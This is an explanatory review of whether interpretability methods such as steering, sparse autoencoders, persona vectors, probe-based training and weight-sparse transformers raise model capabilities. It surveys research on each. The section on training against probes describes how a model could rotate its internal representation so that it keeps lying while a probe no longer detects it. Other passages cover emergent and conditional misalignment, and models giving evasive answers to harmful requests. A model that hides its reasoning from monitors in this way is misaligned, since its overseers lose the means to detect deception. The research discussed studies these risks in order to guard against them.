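| Method | Unsafe requests refused (%) | Safe requests refused (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
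| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Steering with the feature had the effect the researchers wanted, but it greatly reduced the model's MMLU score. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so the resulting score of 36% isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The steered model scored lower because it gave wrong answers, and on MMLU it picked option C far too often. O'Brien and colleagues checked for refusals to answer the test questions and found none. Amplifying a feature that makes the model discuss Western philosophy could lower the scores even more. In one answer, the model said that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore doesn't seem to be specific to steering for safety. It also appeared in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose GSM8K score fell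 from 78.9% to 60.7%.

The researchers do not explain the damage. If rescaling and overlap were the cause, strongly amplifying any feature would do harm. That fits the philosophy result, but they did not test it. A larger dictionary might contain narrower features that do less harm. They also suggest steering only when a separate classifier suspects that a request is unsafe. This would spare most ordinary conversations, but at best it would restore the original scores.

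### Prompting, fine-tuning and probes

By early 2025 it was clear that steering needed a fair comparison with simpler methods. AxBench, a benchmark published that January, provided one. Christopher Potts, who credits interpretability with many improvements to attention, helped to create it. A model receives an ordinary instruction, such as to write a poem, and the method under test has to work a chosen concept into the answer. Another language model then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities: fluency, following the instruction, and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean

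$$\frac{3}{1/\text{fluency} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{concept}}$$

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent answer that is full of bridges but ignores the question therefore scores nothing. If it half follows the instruction, it scores $3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5$ out of 2.

Prompting worked much better than the other methods. Sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple alternatives, and worse than LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed.

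Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels partly explain why steering with features did badly on AxBench. AxBench had used labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, to the tags people put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. If a feature was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", they gave it that label. They kept the 50 best matches from a site and chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one for all. On several sites, steering then scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, though prompting still did better.

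This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA is biased towards steering. Jørgensen and Hansen selected features that already showed signs of steering well, so they in effect chose concepts that suit the method. The LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also improved with the simpler Stack Exchange tags, and LoRA might have too.

They consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. The objection is good if the aim is to find out whether features are real. It doesn't matter to a developer who wants a better product, since writing a prompt takes a minute and training a dictionary of features takes a lot of computing power.

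Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the dictionaries on a different task, detecting harmful requests (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The team had expected detectors based on a few clear features to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the model's activity and so might pick up accidental patterns in the probe's training data. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on different kinds of request, some disguised with tricks that were not in the training examples.

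The simple probe scored 0.999 on the new requests, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. No single feature separated even the training examples well. About 20 features together separated them well but did noticeably worse on the new requests. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the dictionary lost information, since even an ordinary probe did worse when it used the reconstructed activity.

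The features did help the team find a mistake in its data. One of the features that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could also detect problems of this kind. After these results and others, the DeepMind team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool.

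Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the team had drawn too specific a conclusion. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat an ordinary probe at this task, because there was never a strong reason to think that using fewer concepts would help. He also doesn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier, so he thinks a simple method's success suggests that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people thought. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that several failures had changed his mind, and that such a large gap suggested the dictionaries hadn't found the right concepts.

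Both may be right, and either way the results count against large capability gains from this tool. A dictionary without a clean feature for harmful intent may well lack one for sound mathematical reasoning. Detecting harmful requests is a safety task, so the failures also fit Lucius Bushnaq's expectation that interpretability would stay weak for both safety and capabilities.

### Steering a base model into reasoning steps

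Better evidence for a capabilities gain comes from reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers have two main ways to make one from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers as it tries many problems. Distillation, in this setting, trains it to imitate a stronger model's chains of reasoning.

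*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared 100 chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 explored more approaches, tested examples, expressed uncertainty and went back to earlier steps, while ordinary models tended to go straight through a problem. The paper used behaviours of this kind as targets for steering.

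In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether base models can already do these things but don't do them at the right time. The figures here come from the version they revised for a 2026 conference.

They first collected chains of reasoning from a reasoning model. For each sentence, they averaged the model's internal activity, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. They limited the autoencoder to between 5 and 15 features so that each would have to represent a broad type of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. The autoencoder determined these categories, and a language model only wrote their descriptions.

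Next they needed steering directions that would produce each type of step in the base model. They ran the base model over the same chains and found the positions where it would have chosen a different next token from the reasoning model. The autoencoder identified the type of step at each position. They then adjusted one direction per type, along with a small network that sets its strength, to make the base model more likely to choose the reasoning model's token.

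The hybrid solves a new problem by running the two models side by side. When they agree on the next token, the hybrid outputs it. When they disagree, the autoencoder identifies a type of step from the reasoning model's activations, and the matching direction steers the base model, which then generates the token itself.

The table gives the accuracy of some of these hybrids on MATH500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The last column is the share of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models that each hybrid closed.

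| Reasoning model's training and size | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 0.5 billion | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.5 billion | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 billion | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50 |
| Reinforcement learning, 32 billion | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| Distillation, 8 billion | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1 |
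| Distillation, 32 billion | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |

Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning, but only about 10% for distilled ones. The 76% average slightly overstates the result for the larger models. At 7 and 32 billion parameters, hybrids closed most of the gap on easy school problems but only 50 to 60% on the harder sets. Even so, an increase from 61.1% to 81.8% without changing the base model's weights is far more than steering achieved in any of the earlier studies.

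Control experiments suggest that the directions matter. Venhoff and colleagues ran them on the 1.5-billion- and 32-billion-parameter pairs trained with reinforcement learning, where the full method closed about 77% of the gap on average across two benchmarks. The hybrids did worse than the base models with random directions of the same length, and closed only 20 to 28% of the gap with the learned directions but a random type of step.

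### A new ability or elicitation?

These results mostly point to elicitation. The hybrids trained on reinforcement-learning pairs steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens, using at most 15 directions. Each direction is the same for every problem, so a direction for "check the last step" can't contain the answer to a particular one. The base model must already be able to do the checking itself.

But the hybrid gets a lot of help from the reasoning model, which in effect reveals at every token whether it would have written something else. This alone could save a base model from a mistake, because a push away from its first choice may be enough to make it write its second. Judging roughly from the control with random types of step, this could explain perhaps a quarter of the gap. The directions were also trained on the reasoning model's tokens, so they may contain some of what it learned. The base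 model and the hybrid used the same prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much a better prompt or a few worked examples would have achieved.

The result for distilled models is harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues think distillation teaches new types of step that the base model can't perform under any steering, but they concede their method may have failed to find the right directions. Larger distilled models recovered more of the gap, which would make sense if larger base models can already perform more of the steps.

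Whichever explanation is right, anyone who can run the hybrid already has the reasoning model, which takes less compute to run alone and nearly always scores higher. Any capabilities gain would therefore have to come from what developers learn about training. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, a developer might be able to teach that with much less compute. Venhoff and colleagues mention more efficient development of reasoning models as a possible use of their work, and they cite a study in which a minimal version of LoRA recovered 73 to 90% of reasoning performance.

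That study makes the idea more plausible but reduces the credit due to steering, since a developer can train a small set of added weights without identifying any reasoning steps. Steering provided more detailed evidence for a view that was already gaining support from other methods. One study had found that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies patterns from earlier training, and another that training on a single well-chosen example could noticeably improve a model's reasoning.

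A hybrid that didn't need the reasoning model would be a more direct gain. Some researchers already use small probes to decide when to steer a model and when to make it go back a step. If a probe on the base model's activations could replace the reasoning model and still recover most of the gap between the two models, steering would make the base model stronger with little extra compute. That would count as a capabilities insight even if the base model already had the skill.

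### Steering in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how useful steering is for improving models. In the April 2026 version of their survey, Zhang and colleagues list better capability as one of the main aims of practical interpretability, and include work on languages, knowledge and reasoning under it. Jørgensen and Hansen defend sparse autoencoders against their critics, but describe steering as "*controlled* damage" that makes a model "less useful in production". They recommend it mainly for checking what a feature does.

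Side effects remain the main obstacle. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026) studies how to predict them before anyone steers the model. Reliable predictions would help developers avoid the features with the worst side effects, though avoiding damage is a more modest goal than raising performance. Some researchers instead use directions such as persona vectors, which represent character traits, during training, so that the finished model can run without steering.

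None of the studies described here used steering to improve a deployed model's performance. Golden Gate Claude, a one-day demonstration, was the only steered model among them that the public could use. The reasoning hybrids come closest to a useful gain, but their tests covered only mathematics, and most of the types of reasoning step that the autoencoders found were suited to mathematics.

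## Using internal features to train models

Developers can also use internal features during training. This changes the model's weights, so nobody has to steer the finished model. The table shows four ways to use features in training.

| Method | What goes in | What changes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Candidate texts, and a reading of the model's activity on each | The examples the model trains on | A model trained in the ordinary way on different data |
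| Adding or removing a direction | Ordinary training data and a direction | The model's activity, but only while it trains | A model that has learned the task but less of an unwanted trait |
| Rewarding an internal reading | The model's answers, and a score that a probe gives each one | The weights, in whatever way raises the score | A model whose answers score better |
| Updating selected components | Ordinary training data and a list of components | The weights of those components | A model that is mostly identical to the original |

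Most of the published experiments are meant to correct bad behaviour, but a method that controls what a model learns could also make it more capable.

### Persona vectors

Fine-tuning often teaches a model more than the developer intended. For example, models trained to write insecure code sometimes become malicious in other contexts too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program proposed a defence based on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that represent character traits such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make up facts.

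According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract such a direction automatically from a plain description of the trait. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, set out the steps. A language model answers questions that tend to bring out the trait, first with instructions to show it and then with instructions to show its opposite. Another model acts as a judge and discards answers that don't fit. The researchers then run the model they want to protect on both sets of answers, average its activity at one layer, and subtract:

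$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

The subtraction cancels most of what the two sets have in common, such as their topics and grammar.

In preventative steering, the developer adds $\epsilon v$ to the model's activity during fine-tuning to stop it from learning the trait, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength, and stops adding it afterwards. Suppose the training data fit best when the model's activity along $v$ is 10, and the model starts at 2. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 8. If the developer adds 8, training doesn't change the weights to increase the activity along $v$. If the developer adds 12, training changes the weights to lower the activity by 4, so once the 12 is removed, the finished model is at −2, with less of the trait than it had at the start.

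Grant and colleagues measured this push for six traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, and found that preventative steering reversed it. But removing the push from the training signal only weakened the protection that steering gave, so the push can't fully explain that protection. When they fine-tuned the model on evil answers, a judge scored its evil at 91.9 out of 100 without preventative steering and 37.5 with it. Adding a random vector of the same length made almost no difference.

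*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a sequel to the persona vectors paper, tested how the method affects learning new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 facts from after the same Qwen model's training cutoff raised its accuracy on them from 6% to 93%. It also made the model hallucinate more, perhaps because a new fact and an invented one both require the model to say something it has no basis for. With enough preventative steering during training to keep hallucination at its original level, accuracy was 79%. Steering the model after ordinary fine-tuning to reach that same level left accuracy at 37% and substantially lowered its MMLU score.

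Preventative steering left the MMLU score unchanged in this test and hardly affected it when the researchers trained on harmless medical data. The method therefore preserved general ability without raising it, but the model learned fewer of the facts the developer wanted to teach.

### Concept ablation and simpler fixes

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues published in 2025, removes directions instead of adding them. Researchers look for features connected with the unwanted behaviour, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and delete each one's direction $d$ from the model's activity during training:

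$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

If $h = (3, 5)$ and $d = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 5)$. The model can't use that direction to fit the data, so it has to learn the task some other way.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, with 24 and 32 billion parameters. But every new model needs its own sparse autoencoders and a person to interpret the features, and it is unknown whether the method works on other model families and sizes.

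In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who worked on concept ablation, expects such methods to work when the model can fit the data without the targeted concept. Training tends to favor the solution that is easiest to learn. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious, so the intervention only has to make the malicious solution harder to learn than the narrow one. If the model can't fit the data without the concept, the intervention has to withstand every workaround that training could produce. Similarly, the interpretability company Goodfire says in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that deleting a concept's direction from the training signal eventually fails if the data require the concept, because the model learns a new way to express it.

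Inoculation prompting has the same aim but doesn't use interpretability. During training, the developer adds a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, then removes it afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) argues that this is easier to adopt because only the prompts change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites an experiment in which inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%. That paper recommends stopping training earlier, which also requires no access to the model's internals.

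Grant and colleagues made the fairest comparison between inoculation prompting and preventative steering. They wrote all the evil training answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective defence should let the model learn. They adjusted the strength of each method so that the model still wrote about half its text in capitals, compared with 99% for an unprotected model. At those settings, the evil score was 31.5 with inoculation prompting and 37.5 with steering. Stronger settings of either method blocked nearly all the evil, but also the capitals.

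Steering worked much better than inoculation when the model was already evil. With further training on evil data, steering lowered the score by 61 points compared with unprotected training, while inoculation lowered it by less than one. The inoculation runs drew each prompt at random from a set of three. A single fixed prompt, the usual practice, works better, but it still removed much less of an existing trait than steering did.

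Neither result shows that the finished model is safe in every context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions, including inoculation, can hide misalignment until something in the context triggers it. It also says that companies don't commonly use preventative steering to train production models, but it cites a study that found inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% and recommended it for production training. Inoculation, which doesn't need interpretability, therefore works about as well as preventative steering for preventing a new trait and seems closer to practical use.

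### Choosing data with a probe

A model's internal activity can also help developers choose its training data. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, using Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model with no alignment training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A linear probe scored the toxicity of each reply from the model's activity at layer 20, and the researchers paired the lowest- and highest-scoring replies to each comment. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to make the lower-scoring reply in each pair more likely relative to the other.

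The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. When an ordinary text classifier chose the pairs instead, it fell to 11%. Averaging ten probes didn't help, as 15% of replies were still toxic. Wehner and Fritz had expected the classifier to do better because toxicity is visible in the text. They ran each version only once and tested it on 100 comments, so the differences are uncertain.

They consider probes more promising for dishonesty, which is often impossible to detect from the text alone. The same reasoning applies to capabilities. A developer could choose training texts that activate features for careful reasoning, but to be worthwhile, this method would have to pick better texts than a small text classifier, which takes much less computation to run than a large model.

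### Features as rewards

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answers, as it can in mathematics and much of coding. Long factual answers are harder to score because every claim needs checking. A strong model with web search can do this, but it is expensive. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) instead used a model's own internal activity to score its answers.

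The researchers used Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled examples, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's internal activity. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is made up. If a claim looks false, Gemma must keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimate how well a retraction or correction resolves the problem. The reward is their scores multiplied by ratings for clear and relevant writing.

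The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It generated 32 possible corrections for each suspect claim and used the probes to help choose one. The reduction has three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less without help.
- 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
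- 13 came from the corrections themselves.

The original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, about half of the headline figure, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning. The trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so its 10-point improvement didn't come from saying less.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost at least $344,064, or 90 times as much. The model's general ability stayed about the same. Its MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, its GSM8K score rose from 72.3 to 73.0, and most other scores changed by less than a point.

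Reducing false claims is a narrow capabilities gain. A reward that takes little compute and works on tasks no program can check could matter much more, because it would extend reinforcement learning to many more tasks. Prasad and colleagues next want to apply the method to sycophancy and to overlong code and reasoning.

It is less clear how much the saving depends on interpretability. Goodfire did show that the probes get more information out of Gemma than asking it for grades does. When choosing among 256 attempts at each correction, the probes were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's own grades. But Gemini's labels defined what counted as right, and a small text classifier trained on the same labels might also be cheap to run. The main comparisons don't include one. A commenter on Nanda's post pointed out that an ordinary reward model, which developers have long used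 to score answers, is basically a probe on a language model's last layer. On that view, Goodfire changed where the probe reads and what it measures, but the general technique was already standard.

### Updating selected components

Some researchers use interpretability tools to decide which parts of a model to train. This relates more directly to capabilities because the usual aim is to improve a skill or use less memory. Zhang and colleagues survey many examples. Several teams found neurons that respond to particular languages and got significant gains by updating less than 1% of the model. Sergeev and Kotelnikov (2025) scored attention heads by their impact and reported that updating 0.01% of the parameters, in the layers with the most influential heads, significantly improved understanding. Another team located the heads and feed-forward layers that matter most for calculation and trained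 only those. Circuit-tuning builds up the circuit for a task step by step and trains only that circuit to preserve the model's other abilities.

The optimizer Adam keeps two extra numbers for each weight it trains. At four bytes each, these numbers take up 64 gigabytes of memory for a model with 8 billion weights, but only 0.64 gigabytes if the developer trains 1% of them. Computation falls by much less because every token still passes through the whole model.

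LoRA saves a similar amount of memory without requiring anyone to find out what the components do. Zhang and colleagues say that selective fine-tuning often matches or beats training the whole model, but the more important comparisons are with LoRA and with a random selection of the same size. If most small subsets of weights are enough to learn a task, locating the right one adds little. Some selection rules also involve very little understanding of the model. One updates the components that receive the largest training signals, after its developers found that 1% of components can account for 99% of the signal's size. Another first trains the whole model briefly to see which neurons change.

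Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning depends on a few components. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a circuit analysis in which supervised fine-tuning and distillation produced many new reasoning heads, while reinforcement learning activated far fewer. That result would favour training only those heads. But the paper also cites experiments by Sinii and colleagues in which the gains from reinforcement learning were spread across the network.

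Attention patterns could also help train models. Some heads attend to the reasoning steps that most influence the final answer, so a developer could give those steps more of the credit when the answer is right. Hu, Gu and colleagues still list using such findings to improve training as future research. Bottom-up Policy Optimization, a method in Zhang and colleagues' survey, already applies reinforcement learning selectively to early layers, on the grounds that they keep more possibilities open.

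### Could a model learn to hide from the probe?

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, by Olah and his co-authors, argues that feedback on how a model reaches its decisions could teach it to make the right ones for the right reasons. The article also warns, in a passage quoted in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, that developers would be training the model to look good in their interface, which "may lead to the model fooling us".

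Training a model to lower a probe's score can remove the bad behaviour or change how the model represents it. Suppose a probe reads the direction $(1, 0)$, and the model's activation when it lies is $(3, 4)$, which gives a score of 3. If training rotates that activation to $(0, 5)$, the score falls to zero, but the later layers can learn to read the new direction, so that the model still lies and the probe no longer detects it.

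The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". Many critics want developers to keep interpretability as a test set, used only to audit finished models. When Goodfire announced its plans in 2026, the LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* objected that any interpretability technique eventually degrades under training pressure.

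Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail in this way, so for its hallucination work it ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the trained model's text, so the trained model can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. It can still learn to write text that misleads the probe, but Prasad and colleagues found that learning to correct hallucinations was easier. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model as on the original. Using a frozen copy avoids much of the danger but loses some of the benefit Olah and his co-authors hoped for, because the reward no longer depends on how the trained model reached its answer.

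Goodfire also suggests using fast tools during training and separate, slower, more thorough ones for the final audit. It admits that this helps less if the tools depend on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts.

Nanda thinks the critics are too quick to rule out the research. He argues that all training optimises an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle why internal measures must be worse than external ones. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a test set. He expects uses that only improve capabilities, such as teaching a model to write tidier code, to harm auditing less than attempts to train away deception would. One commenter replied that AI companies will adopt any technique that helps their products unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide. Nanda had argued that changing a frontier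 company's training software wasn't worth the trouble without a large benefit, but another commenter estimated that adding a probe would take a few days.

Experiments so far have had mixed results. Wehner and Fritz cite one study in which training with lie detectors produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the setup, and another in which models learned to evade simple linear probes but not more robust designs. In their own DPO experiment, toxicity remained easy to detect. New probes scored 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1 after training with probes and 0.77 after training with the text classifier.

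*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the objection more directly. For each token of an answer, one or more probes give scores $z_k$, with a positive score indicating harmfulness or dishonesty. Training minimises

$$\sum_k \max(0,\; 1 + z_k)$$

averaged over tokens, plus a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on ordinary requests. A score of 2 costs 3, while a score of −1 or lower costs nothing. Unlike in Goodfire's method, the training signal passes through the probe into the model's own activity, so the model has every opportunity to hide.

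When the researchers kept the probes fixed, the penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they updated the probes after each training step, the models' behaviour changed. Qwen3-14B's honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several, and the model kept its general ability. New linear probes could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly in two of the trained versions, with scores of 0.98 and 0.99. For harmfulness, the scores were 0.85 to 0.90, close to those for the original models.

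The results for harmful requests are less reassuring, because the trained models almost never refused openly. Asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other answers were empty or garbled. DPO on ordinary pairs of answers did about as well as the probes once it had 5,000 pairs, but worse with fewer.

Nanda had expected regularly updated probes to be riskier than fixed ones, because they might train a model to represent things in ways that no probe can read. In this experiment, the updated probes changed the models' behaviour, and new probes still worked afterwards. But the largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. They leave open whether the result would hold under the stronger training pressure that a frontier company would apply.

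## What it costs to build a model that can be understood

Developers can also design a network to be easier to understand, then measure how the design affects its performance. If understanding and capability always rose together, as Lucius Bushnaq roughly expects, networks designed this way should perform at least as well as ordinary ones.

Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in a 2023 discussion about publishing interpretability research. He observed that in most examples, the more interpretable models were less capable. His examples included splitting a network into modules, forcing its information through a narrow bottleneck, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to fool the model. He acknowledged some exceptions, including tools for editing models and some architectures. He also thought it might be especially important to publish methods with this trade-off.

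Bushnaq was talking about what people know, while Casper was talking about a property of the network. A readable network can be weaker than an ordinary one and still teach researchers something that helps them build stronger networks. Casper's examples show that readable models often aren't an advance in themselves, but they don't rule out capability gains from studying such models.

### SoLU and the features it hid

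In June 2022 Anthropic tried to make neurons more readable without losing performance. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers. The usual function, GeLU, multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that neuron alone. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

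Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents a feature with a vector of length 4. If the feature has a neuron to itself, the input is $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ and the output is about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$. If the feature is spread evenly, the input is $(2, 2, 2, 2)$, which has the same length. Softmax then gives each neuron a weight of a quarter, so the output is $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, with a length of only 1. Training therefore favors giving each feature its own neuron.

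With SoLU alone, models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Superposition would explain this, since SoLU discourages storing more features in a layer than it has neurons.

Adding a layer normalisation step after SoLU recovered the lost performance. The researchers trained models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, and each performed like an ordinary model whose size was within 5% of its own. Training was less than 1% slower.

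"Softmax Linear Units" compares 60 neurons from a SoLU model with 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes. The evaluators, who didn't know which model a neuron came from, spent a minute or two on the passages that activated it most strongly. They counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 50-billion-parameter model. It also made the first feed-forward layer, where the team had previously made almost no progress, much easier to study. For example, the team found separate early neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

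Unfortunately, the normalisation that rescued performance also undid part of SoLU's effect. Softmax divides every entry by the same total, and normalisation cancels any factor that all the entries share:

$$\mathrm{LN}\bigl(x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)\bigr) \approx \mathrm{LN}\bigl(x \odot e^{x}\bigr)$$

If a layer contains only spread-out features, SoLU shrinks them and the normalisation enlarges them again. Later layers can then use features that are almost invisible to a researcher who looks at the neurons before normalisation. One researcher checked this on a neuron for the words "left" and "right" by sorting about a thousand examples. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after normalisation than before. The check was informal and not blinded.

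Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand many more features. They later became more pessimistic about their readability test, which examined only strong activations. Further experiments suggested that a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active, especially if a designer has optimised the model to make strong activations clear.

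SoLU is a weak counterexample to Casper's pattern. Performance stayed level and more neurons became interpretable, but the model may have kept its performance by making other features harder to detect. The researchers insisted on level performance because they thought companies would be unlikely to spend millions of dollars more to train an equally good model, even if it were much easier to interpret.

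### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers later gave up a lot of efficiency to get much clearer circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until the sparsest models had about one non-zero weight in a thousand. Each neuron had so few connections that the model could not easily spread a concept across many neurons.

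The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do it with everything else held at its average activity. Each circuit had to reach an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data.

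The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

Another circuit showed why such models can be useful even if nobody deploys them. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

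However, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply full matrices, so they gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement, for instance because their training leaves many neurons permanently inactive, but they consider sparse models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

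The trade-off changes with model size. When the researchers fixed the total number of weights, making more of them zero produced smaller circuits but a worse model. When they made the model larger and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, both its loss and its circuits improved. They struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

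They hope instead to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activity and an ordinary model's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. This approach depends on the two kinds of model computing things in similar ways. Barez and colleagues find support for the idea that similar circuits recur across models, but less support for the stronger idea that models converge on the same internal representations.

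Later research supports the claim that weight-sparse models are easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Limiting how many neurons are active at once, without restricting the weights, may hurt performance much less. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) fits a formula to the losses of models with different feed-forward widths and numbers of active neurons. By that formula, if the number of active neurons is halved, the layer needs to be only about 1.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. The paper suggests that highly sparse models might therefore match ordinary ones, since mixture-of-experts designs already add width without a proportional increase in compute. This is an extrapolation, and a model with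 few active neurons can still have dense connections that are hard to trace.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A developer can train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activity instead of redesigning the model, but the readable version this produces is incomplete. Researchers can measure how much is missing by replacing the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checking how much worse the model's predictions become.

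In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI replaced GPT-4's residual stream at one layer, about five sixths of the way through the model, with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, the share of the loss it recovers compared with setting the activity to zero. The two figures are compatible because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. If the normal loss is 2.0 and zeroing the stream raises it to 12.0, recovering 98.2% of the difference still leaves the loss 0.18 above normal, which is a large increase for a language model.

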